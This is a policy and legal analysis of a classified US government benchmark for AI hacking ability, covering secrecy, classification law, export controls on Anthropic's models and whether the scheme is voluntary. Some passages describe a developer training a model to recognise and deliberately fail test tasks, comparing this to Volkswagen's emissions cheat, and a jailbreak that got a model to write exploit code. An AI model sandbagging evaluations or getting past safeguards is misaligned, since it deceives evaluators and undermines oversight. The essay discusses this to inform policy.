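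But a test made only of old or artificial flaws can't show whether a model can discover flaws that nobody knows about. The model may have read about the old flaws during training, and a flaw that a tester plants on purpose may be easier to spot than one a programmer left by accident. The tester has to try the model on real software, as Irregular does in FrontierCyber. The tasks in such a test ("break into this phone") are harmless, but each success is dangerous because it produces a new way to break into phones.

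This premise justifies classifying many of the tasks and the records of what models did on them, at least until somebody fixes the flaws. It also justifies classifying some of the method, such as the monitoring tools a model has to get past. It doesn't apply to a token budget, a rule about retests or a threshold of half the tasks, which contain no flaws.

Secrecy also puts defenders at a disadvantage. Hickok noted that many cybersecurity professionals at companies that run critical infrastructure would not know what the tests found. These are some of the people the order is supposed to help. The agency could reduce this problem by sending them patches and warnings without the test records, so it is a reason to share the findings but not to publish the tasks.

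A developer that runs a closed model on its own computers can normally see every prompt sent to it, including the NSA's. Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a model through a company-controlled service or running a version inside a government environment. Secret tasks are much safer in a government environment. If the NSA uses the company's service, it has to rely on the developer not to look at or keep the prompts, so the tasks may not be secret from the company being tested.

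### Leaks into training data

Even a test with no dangerous content can be worth keeping secret. When a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in the training data for later models, which then score well partly from memory. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* calls this train-test contamination.

A small leak would be enough to change a designation. For example, a model might normally solve 45% of the tasks on a 200-task test with a cut-off of 50%. If 20 tasks leak into its training data and it learns to solve them all, its expected score rises to 50.5% (81 of the other 180 tasks, plus the 20). It would then probably have a slightly better than even chance of being designated, without being any better at hacking new targets.

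Because the score can lead to a designation, a developer could also want a lower one, which is unusual in AI benchmarking. Suppose a model would normally solve 55% of 200 tasks, and its developer trains it to fail 20 that it recognises. Its expected score falls to 49.5%. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars. Their software recognised the official US emissions test, whose procedure was public, from the way the car was being driven, and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. A developer that knew the exact format of the NSA's test could try the same approach, which gives some support to hiding details of the method as well as the tasks.

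However, testers in ordinary AI research solve this problem without hiding the rule. They keep a held-out test set of questions that developers never see, and publish how the scoring works. NIST started a program of this kind in July 2026, less than two months after Trump signed the order. The program's road map, NIST (2026), describes "blind data" in a "sequestered" environment, with common metrics and scoring. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three tasks involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

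The quantum task shows how much a tester can publish without giving away the questions. A quantum dot is a tiny structure that can trap single electrons. The model receives part of a diagram of electrical measurements and estimates the probabilities that it shows one dot, two dots or none. NIST's *AITE Test Results* explains the task and names the metric, which is the mean squared difference between the model's probabilities and an expert's. It also includes a sample entry with a score of 0.27 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.30. A developer can understand what NIST is measuring and how precise the result is, but can't train a model on the test images.

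The comparison with hacking isn't perfect, because a wrong answer about a quantum dot has no legal consequences and so nobody has much reason to cheat. Held-out tests can also leak through their scores. A developer that could submit hundreds of slightly different models and see each exact score would gradually learn what raises or lowers the result, without seeing any of the tasks. An agency can prevent this without hiding the threshold, by limiting submissions or rounding the scores it gives back.

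Quality control is a harder problem. Hidden tasks can be broken, far too easy or irrelevant to real attacks, and outsiders can't point this out. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told TMD that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". NIST at least invites outside researchers and other experts to contribute data to its program. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien), a set of comments from a think tank that mostly welcomed the order, Theo Bearman described the process as "entirely government-internal" and proposed giving qualified outside evaluators access to models. Outside experts can get clearances, so this could be done while the tasks stay secret, but secrecy would still prevent the open criticism that usually exposes bad benchmarks.

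### What a threshold would tell an adversary

A threshold contains no flaws and nobody can train a model on it, so the argument for hiding it is instead that it would reveal what the government fears. Officials might set the threshold by asking which attacks American networks can withstand. An adversary who knew the threshold could then infer that models above it can probably get through. The adversary could look for an open model with a similar score on public tests and download it for free.

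The strength of the case for secrecy depends on the form of the threshold. An adversary would learn almost nothing from a bare number, such as a pass mark of 50% on a secret set of tasks, but neither would a developer, because it can't run the tasks to see whether its model would pass. A description in words, such as "can take over a medium-sized company's network without human help", would be far more useful to a developer but would also reveal a little more to an adversary.

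Publication probably wouldn't tell an adversary much that it couldn't already find out. A foreign intelligence service can run open models against copies of the same commercial software that American companies use. It can also read what governments have published. AISI has reported how many steps of a simulated attack each leading model completed, and CAISI published Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench five weeks after the order. Anyone following the news knows that Mythos led to the order and could reasonably guess that the threshold is near Mythos Preview's level. Publication would make that guess more precise, which may do some harm but seems unlikely to do much.

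A threshold tied to a particular defence would be an exception. If the threshold were "gets past the intrusion alarms on Treasury networks", attackers could learn something useful about those networks from it, and officials would be right to classify it. No public evidence shows whether the actual threshold is like this. The best policy would be to choose a threshold that doesn't depend on a secret about a specific network, which would mostly avoid the problem.

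Another worry is that developers would aim to score just below a published threshold. If a developer does this by making a model that is actually worse at hacking, that is a good outcome for the government. It is a problem only if the developer lowers the score without reducing the ability. To do that, the developer has to recognise the tasks, and keeping them secret already protects against this.

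Officials might also like a secret threshold for a reason they haven't offered publicly. The scheme is voluntary, so a developer that knows its model would qualify could decide to stay away. A careful developer that doesn't know the threshold may submit every model to be safe, which would give the government more models to examine. But this is a bargaining advantage over American companies and has little to do with foreign adversaries. Secrecy could also reduce submissions, because some developers will avoid a process they can't understand.

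### Designated models, partners and the framework

Thieves would learn from a published designation that a model is worth stealing. If the model is still under development, publication might also reveal that it exists, which developers normally keep secret. Both concerns are much weaker after a public release. Developers advertise how capable their models are, and Anthropic publicly cited concerns about hacking as its reason for holding Mythos back. So there is a good case for keeping a designation secret until launch, but a weak one for keeping it secret indefinitely. The same applies to the score, unless publishing it would reveal something about the tasks.

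Whether to keep the list of partners secret is harder to decide. A small utility with early access to a powerful hacking model could become a target for criminals who want to use its account. But officials could publish the selection criteria, the number of partners and their industries without naming anyone. They could also say whether foreign governments can be partners, which Axios reported as an open question in August. Publishing the partners' names would also reveal something about a developer's customers, but that is a commercial secret, which needs a different justification from a national security secret.

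None of the premises gives much reason to keep the framework itself secret. As far as anyone has reported, it contains no test tasks, and officials have already gone through it with a group of companies. Londoño (2026) makes this point in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He agrees that officials shouldn't publish details that could help someone carry out an attack, but he sees "no justification" for hiding the evaluation criteria or the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art".

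Londoño is right about the definitions but goes a bit too far on the criteria, because some of them may describe how the test works. He also argues that a hidden evaluation defeats its own purpose, which he takes to be public trust. That would be a serious objection to a safety certificate. But the order's main purpose is to help defenders prepare for better hacking tools, and a secret test could do that even if the public didn't trust it. The trust problem matters more for the hospitals, banks and foreign buyers that must decide whether to use these models.

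Officials could argue that an unpublished framework is easier to change and that companies negotiate more openly in private. These are ordinary reasons for keeping a working document internal, but they would apply equally to most regulations, which agencies have to publish.

### What US law allows officials to classify

The rules for classifying information come mainly from the president. The current rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Barack Obama signed and which was still in force in the summer of 2026. ISOO's *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* (2026), a notice from the National Archives office that oversees classification, gives agencies guidance on the reviews the order requires. ExecutiveGov's *EO Grants Federal Officials Full Access to Unclassified Agency Data* describes a later order that left the basic rules unchanged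 but directed agency heads to review whether their policies lead to more classification than national security requires.

Section 1.1 of the 2009 order has four conditions, which closely follow those in its predecessor, the White House's *Executive Order 12958*:

1. An official with "original classification authority" makes the decision. The president, the vice president, agency heads whom the president has chosen and officials to whom they delegate the power have this authority.
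2. The US government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
3. The information falls into one of eight categories.
4. The official determines that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Officials are not supposed to classify information if there is significant doubt about whether it needs classification.

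Three of the eight categories could cover a hacking benchmark. One is intelligence activities, sources and methods, which would include tasks based on NSA techniques. Another is vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure relating to national security. The third and broadest is scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security, and an official could probably fit a threshold or a model's score into it. A list of private companies with early access to a commercial product is harder to fit into any category.

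Trump's instruction to build a "classified benchmarking process" doesn't settle whether every part of it is classified. Most of the information didn't exist when he signed the order, so someone has to apply the four conditions for classification as the agencies create it. Agencies usually do this with a classification guide, which lists the facts about a program that are classified and at what level. If the NSA has such a guide for the benchmark, it would show whether the threshold is classified and what harm officials expect from releasing the threshold.

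The second condition limits the government's power to classify information that belongs to a company. Anthropic owns Mythos, so officials can't classify its weights or Anthropic's own test results under the 2009 order just because the model is dangerous. They can classify the NSA's score for Mythos, because the NSA produced it. A company could therefore publish its own ExploitBench result for a model, but if the NSA shared its result for the same model with a few employees who have clearances, they couldn't pass it on to uncleared colleagues or investors.

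The 30-day review makes this slightly less clear, because the government may then hold a copy of the model. The 2009 order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to information. Borrowing a model under a confidentiality agreement doesn't seem to give the NSA that authority over the developer's own copy. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design even if a private person worked it out independently. Congress has passed nothing similar for AI hacking ability, although export controls can restrict who gets a model.

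Section 1.7 bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that doesn't need protection for national security. This could matter if, for example, the NSA found a mistake in its test and classified the correction to hide it. A complaint about competition is more likely, since large developers attended the White House briefings and many smaller ones did not. But a small developer would have to show that officials classified the threshold to hurt it, and an unfair effect alone wouldn't be enough.

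These bars were written to stop unnecessary secrecy, but they apply only to classification. The framework, the least sensitive document in the scheme, is unclassified, so officials who withhold it don't have to identify any damage to national security under the 2009 order, and section 1.7 doesn't limit their reasons. Instead, FOIA governs whether they can withhold it.

Even if each part is harmless by itself, section 1.7(e) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new that meets the normal standard for classification. A published threshold, a list of designated models and a set of public benchmark scores might together show fairly precisely what the secret test measures. This is the best legal argument for hiding the less sensitive parts, but officials must still say what the combination reveals and why that is damaging. The argument also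 can't justify hiding every part when releasing one or two would reveal nothing.

Classification is also supposed to end. An official has to choose a date or event for declassification, and if no earlier one is possible, the usual period is ten years. That is very long for a hacking benchmark, because leading models can become too capable for one within months. The agency could instead declassify tasks once it has retired them and vendors have fixed the flaws.

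People with authorised access can challenge a classification they believe is wrong. Anyone can request a review of specific information, and some cases can reach a panel that ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* describes as the last resort. The executive branch sets much of this policy, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* notes, so a president could change the rules with another order.

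### The halt to public capability reports

Until June 2026, the US government regularly published measurements of AI models' hacking ability. In November 2025, for example, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. It reported that the model was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones.

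About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the account, identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind the instruction and linked the decision to fears that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Some officials reportedly thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

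In his letter, Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's role but argued that open results help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had warned businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models.

The pause was incomplete. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 later that month. Both covered Chinese models but included American scores for comparison. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a chart in the Kimi report that tracks the hacking ability of American and Chinese models since early 2025. Officials apparently didn't consider every score from a government hacking test too dangerous to publish, at least when the results favored American models.

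In a letter, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models and had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies (Khanna, 2026). He asked the Commerce Department to justify these steps by September 1. Findings about propaganda contain no software flaws or attack techniques, so none of the arguments for a classified hacking test can explain why CAISI would withhold them.

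By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the White House could change or tone down the centre's findings, while others thought the closer connection might bring it more money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

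A little of the centre's work still reaches the public through partners. On October 28, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from Scale's partnership with the centre. UK AISI continues to publish hacking results and an outline of its tests, including their four difficulty levels and the structure of its simulated networks. American companies that want a recent government measurement of hacking ability now have to rely mostly on the British one.

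## Whether a voluntary designation binds in practice

The Constitution guarantees due process to people whom the government deprives of liberty or property. A developer that wants to see the secret threshold or dispute its model's score therefore has to show that designation deprives it of one or the other. Formally it does not, because section 3(c) rules out reading the order as a licensing requirement. But within a month of Trump signing the order, one leading developer had shut off its two newest models worldwide and another had held back a launch, both because officials intervened.

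Officials can get a company to do something by legal compulsion, by offering a conditional benefit or by informal pressure. Legal compulsion is a command backed by a penalty, such as a ban on selling a product without a licence. A conditional benefit is something the company has no right to, such as a contract, that officials offer on certain terms. With informal pressure, officials make a request and the company has reason to think they will harm it if it refuses. Compulsion gives a company the clearest claim to a fair procedure. The claim is much weaker for a conditional benefit, because a company that turns one down is usually no worse off than before. Informal pressure is the difficult case, because the company has formally agreed to whatever it did.

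Courts sometimes find a formally voluntary arrangement coercive. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, with reminders that it could recommend prosecutions. The commission had no power to ban a book, and distributors were free to ignore it, but the Supreme Court held that it was running a system of informal censorship. The Court also noted that publishers got no notice or hearing before the commission listed their books. That was a free speech case, so a developer couldn't assume that a court would reason the same way about an AI model. Still, a court wouldn't have to accept that a designation is voluntary just because an executive order uses the word.

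### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

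Accounts differ on what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) does not mention such a request. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and called the dispute a misunderstanding.

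On June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter did not specify the security concern.

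Anthropic says the order took effect immediately. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball, a former White House AI adviser, put the notice at about 90 minutes. That may be the time the company had to cut off access. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not restrict.

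Two weeks later, on June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 stayed unavailable. Zvi writes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, an edition of an AI newsletter, that there were more than 100 of these organisations and that Lutnick's letter listed them in an appendix. On June 30, Commerce lifted the controls on both models. In his announcement, reported in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong people. The public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

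By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. DW, relaying a letter from Lutnick that Reuters had seen, reported that the restrictions ended after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. On the same day, Anthropic publicly promised officials expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, as well as staff and computing power for government tests.

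These promises cover much of what section 3(b) asks developers to do voluntarily, and Anthropic made them a month before the framework was finished. The company presented them as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It had already cooperated with government testers for nearly two years, so it would probably have done some of this anyway. But its main product was under an export ban when it made the promises, so it wasn't negotiating freely, and outsiders can't tell how much it would have offered without the ban.

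Sacks and Anthropic also disagree about whether the jailbreak justified the directive. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic has a stake in the outcome, but its claim is specific enough for others to check if they have Amazon's report.

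The government's evidence is harder to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the directive before a House committee in July. He said that it rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", and that CAISI does such assessments for Commerce (S&P Global, 2026). Ball wrote at the time that CAISI had been under a stop-work order for most of the dispute. But Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI seems to have viewed the safeguards more favourably than the directive implied.

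### The legal authority for the directive

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited two sources of authority for the directive. One was a regulation on exports for military-intelligence uses. The other was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Commerce did not issue the directive under Executive Order 14409, and the directive was not a designation. The departments still had seven weeks to set up the classified test, and the reported concern was a weakness in Fable's safeguards, which a score for raw hacking ability wouldn't measure.

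The regulation fits the letter poorly. It concerns users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. Commerce also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet counts as receiving an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. If Anthropic gave a Canadian engineer in San Francisco a copy of Fable's weights, the rule would plausibly apply. But a Canadian customer who asks Fable to fix a spreadsheet receives only the answer, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Rozenshtein notes that the House passed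 a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

Commerce could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay in the Harvard Law Review objects that the rules already exclude a similar case. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, but releasing that version to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as a deemed export. Commerce could instead argue that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, such as instructions for building a cyberattack tool. This argument is more promising, but it would justify controls only on those answers, and the letter restricted the models as a whole.

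Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible", which seems fair for the weights. The authority to restrict ordinary remote use is much weaker, and it was that restriction that took the models away from customers.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Legion LegalTech, a litigation software startup, tried to get a court to decide this. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that the company sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion had built Fable into its products and employed developers in Canada, who lost access. It asked the judge to vacate the directive and, according to The Next Web (2026), signalled that it would also seek an injunction to block enforcement.

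According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that Fable counts as "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions for free speech reasons. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes another passage of the complaint, in which Legion said that Anthropic "took no independent action" against it and had acted under threat of enforcement. Legion needed this point because due process restrains only the government. Otherwise, Commerce could have replied that Anthropic chose to switch off its American customers and that Legion's dispute was with Anthropic.

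The court never ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the suit once its access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The controls had lasted 18 days, much less time than a federal court normally takes to decide a new question of export law. The legal question is still open, and Commerce could use the same theory against another developer.

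### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case involved no legal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group at first. It described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House.

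OpenAI complied on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 companies got access and that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" their participation with the government. Telling officials who your customers are is very different from needing their approval. If the withheld emails about partners' clearance concern GPT-5.6, they fit Axios' account better.

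Altman called the limited launch "bad news" in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. It agreed to the limited launch because it considered this "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, so the request delayed OpenAI by roughly two weeks.

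OpenAI's explanation suggests it expected that refusing would delay the broad launch longer than complying. It had good reason to, since Anthropic's most capable public model had been offline for two weeks. But OpenAI was also helping the administration develop the framework at the time, and might have accepted a short delay for the sake of that relationship. Its statement doesn't show which consideration mattered more.

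### The argument over licensing

The administration's case that the scheme is voluntary begins with the order itself, which sets no penalty. The scheme also reportedly leaves out open models and many developers with less advanced systems, so most new AI models would fall outside it. On this view, the events of June were exceptions that predated the framework. Sacks presented the export control as a reluctant last resort against a company that wouldn't fix a specific flaw. InfoQ (2026) quotes him saying the administration wanted Fable back in general release "as soon as possible", and the administration lifted the controls in under three weeks.

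Later events give this view some support. Fortune reported that the companies at the White House briefing in August agreed to the arrangement. On September 30, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation. The administration would have less need to collect such promises if it believed it already had a licensing system.

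Writing for the Center for American Progress in August, Adam Conner made the opposing case. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps add up to one. Officials now determine the standards for frontier models, who gets early access and when companies may release them to the public, roughly as a licensing authority would. He reads the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every future frontier developer, and OpenAI's compliance two weeks later as a sign that the threat was working.

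*What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, had reached a similar conclusion on June 26, calling the scheme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The post has no byline, but Dean Ball almost certainly wrote it. Willison (2026) credits him with an essay on the same subject from the same day, and Zvi's newsletter summary of that essay matches the post's argument. Ball was joining OpenAI around this time, so he had a personal interest in how the government treated frontier developers.

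Ball complains in the post that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer has to do to get approval. Clear published requirements would answer much of this complaint, but they wouldn't satisfy Conner, who mainly objects that the president has taken this power without Congress. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he wants Congress to grant a temporary power with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

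"Licensing" is a slightly misleading word for what happened to Anthropic. Under normal licensing, a company may not release a product until officials approve it. Anthropic released Fable without needing approval, and the government stepped in three days later, which is closer to a product recall. The release of GPT-5.6 looks much more like licensing, because OpenAI waited for officials before a broad launch even though no law required it to.

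### Whether a developer could decline

The two sides would disagree about whether a developer with a model that clearly qualifies could decline the review, release the model on its planned date and suffer no harm from the government as a result. If a developer could do this, the scheme is voluntary in practice, however secretive it is.

In July, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could make the next frontier lab come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of a company that ignores the route set out in the June order, and that the industry now knows this. This is the critics' best evidence, because the official in charge of export controls presented them as the alternative to the voluntary process. However, this was an answer at a hearing, not a written policy. Kessler also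 told the committee that the controls on Anthropic were a step towards objective standards. Asked whether public, industry-wide rules would follow, he said, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

Anthropic's experience is weaker evidence than critics suggest. By its own account, the company worked with the US government and the UK's AISI in the weeks before launch to look for holes in Fable's safeguards, so the directive can't have been a punishment for refusing a review. If Sacks is right, Anthropic refused a later request to fix or withdraw the model, and a legal order followed. Officials would still have turned an informal request into compulsion, but at a different stage from the one the framework covers.

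Anthropic's position was also unusual because the administration had been fighting it in court over an attempt to label it a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. If bad relations explain the directive, a developer on good terms with the White House has less to fear from declining. On June 18, a bipartisan group of House members asked whether rival companies should expect the same treatment, as Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*. The White House made its request to OpenAI a week later, so at least the informal pressure was apparently not limited to Anthropic.

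A developer might reasonably join the framework and accept the certainty of a few weeks' delay to avoid a small chance of losing most of the first few months after release. In a passage that Willison quotes, Ball argues that developers recoup a significant part of a model's enormous training cost in those months, before competitors catch up. A shutdown after launch also breaks products that customers have already built, as happened to Legion's, while a delayed launch does not. Anthropic's models were offline for less than three weeks, and a developer that joins may wait longer than that, up to 30 days, before it can give its model even to trusted partners. But nobody knew on June 12 that the controls would end so quickly.

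Joining may also bring benefits. Smaller labs told Fortune they worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" models. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which covers both hoping for a benefit and fearing a penalty. The decision is harder for companies that officials didn't brief because, as Semafor noted, they would have to choose whether to opt in to a document they haven't read.

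Designation by itself is therefore not legal compulsion, and the framework offers some conditional benefits. The evidence for informal pressure is fairly strong but indirect. Better evidence could come from either direction:

- **For the administration.** A developer openly declines to submit a model that matches the best closed models in hacking ability, releases it on schedule and goes many months without an export letter or a lost government contract.
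- **For the critics.** Records show officials mentioning export controls while asking a developer to delay or change a model, or an export letter gives the lack of a review as a reason.

Five Democratic senators asked for evidence of the second kind in an August 3 letter (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked for the legal basis for any model changes that officials had requested, formally or informally, when the company risked an export control or another penalty by refusing. They also asked how officials record such requests. The administration could easily strengthen its case by stating in writing that Commerce will not count a refusal against a developer, but Kessler's answer to Bera suggested the opposite.

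Full participation by the leading developers would prove little about whether the designation binds, since companies might join out of fear, self-interest or a wish to help defenders. No report has so far identified a developer that declined, but this is weak evidence of pressure because the government doesn't publish who takes part. A company could have refused and released its model without trouble, and the public wouldn't know. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown.

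A developer bringing a due process claim today would have a stronger case against an export letter than against a designation, because the letter imposes a legal duty and the company can count the customers it lost. A designation would become much easier to challenge if officials started citing it as the reason for such letters, because the secret score would then lead directly to a legal restriction.

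## Fair notice to developers

If officials restricted a model because of its score on a classified benchmark, the developer's first complaint would probably be that nobody had told it the threshold. That complaint rests on the legal principle of fair notice, under which people must be able to learn what a rule requires before the government applies it to them.

Fair notice is different from public transparency. Airlines have to follow security directives from the Transportation Security Administration that passengers aren't allowed to read, but the airlines have fair notice because they receive the directives. A published law, by contrast, can be so vague that nobody can tell what it prohibits. So a developer that has read the White House framework might have no fair-notice complaint even if the public never sees it. And publishing a phrase like "state of the art" wouldn't help a developer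 whose model is near the edge of the category.

### What the courts require

The main modern case on fair notice is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012). In 2004 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided that a single expletive could make a broadcast indecent, and it then applied this policy to programmes that Fox and ABC had aired earlier. The Supreme Court ruled for the broadcasters because, according to FindLaw's summary of the decision, the FCC had not given them fair notice that fleeting expletives and momentary nudity could break the rules. The Court said rules must be clear so that companies know what to do and officials do not enforce the law arbitrarily.

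The Court ruled in Fox's favour even though the FCC had not fined the company, because the finding of indecency could have increased a later penalty and hurt Fox's reputation with viewers and advertisers. This reasoning would help a developer that was harmed by a designation but not fined.

A second case concerns an agency that interpreted its own rules in an unexpected way. General Electric rinsed old transformers with solvent to remove PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. ELR's case summary, *General Elec. Co. v. EPA* (1995), explains that the company distilled and recycled the dirty solvent before burning it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) read its rules as requiring the company to burn the whole mixture immediately, and fined it $25,000. Judge David Tatel wrote that the EPA's reading was permissible, but the court set the fine aside because the rules had not given fair warning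 of that reading.

Under the D.C. Circuit's decision in *General Electric Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1995), an agency has given fair notice if a company acting in good faith could identify the standard with "ascertainable certainty" from the agency's rules and other public statements. The court added that an agency can also give notice by contacting a company directly before any violation, for example to say that it needs a permit.

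The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the main law on how federal agencies make decisions, requires agencies to publish their general rules and policies in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal (5 U.S.C. 552(a)(1)). If an agency fails to publish a rule or policy, it may not use it to adversely affect anyone who lacked "actual and timely notice" of its terms.

An adverse effect can be much milder than a fine. In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the Bureau of Indian Affairs had refused welfare payments to Ramon Ruiz because he lived outside his tribe's reservation. The Bureau had put this requirement in an internal manual and never published it. The Supreme Court held that the Bureau couldn't use the requirement against him, although the Court relied partly on the Bureau's own policy of publishing such rules.

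### The exceptions for military and classified matters

Agencies normally have to propose a rule in public and consider comments before adopting it. Section 553 of the APA lifts this duty to the extent that a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". The NSA could probably use this exception to set the threshold without a comment period, although a test meant partly to protect community banks isn't purely military. The agency would still have to publish the final rule, because the exception only removes the duty to consult.

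Section 552(b)(1) exempts properly classified information from all of section 552, including the duty to publish. If the threshold is properly classified, a developer can't use the publication rule to challenge it.

It is less clear whether this exception covers the framework. In August a White House official described it as unclassified, but Bot Mutiny reports that in October the government withheld all seven pages partly under the exemption for classified information. An official may have classified some or all of it in between. The 2009 order on classification allows this even after someone has requested a record, but only if a senior official is involved. If nobody properly classified the framework, the publication rule could still apply.

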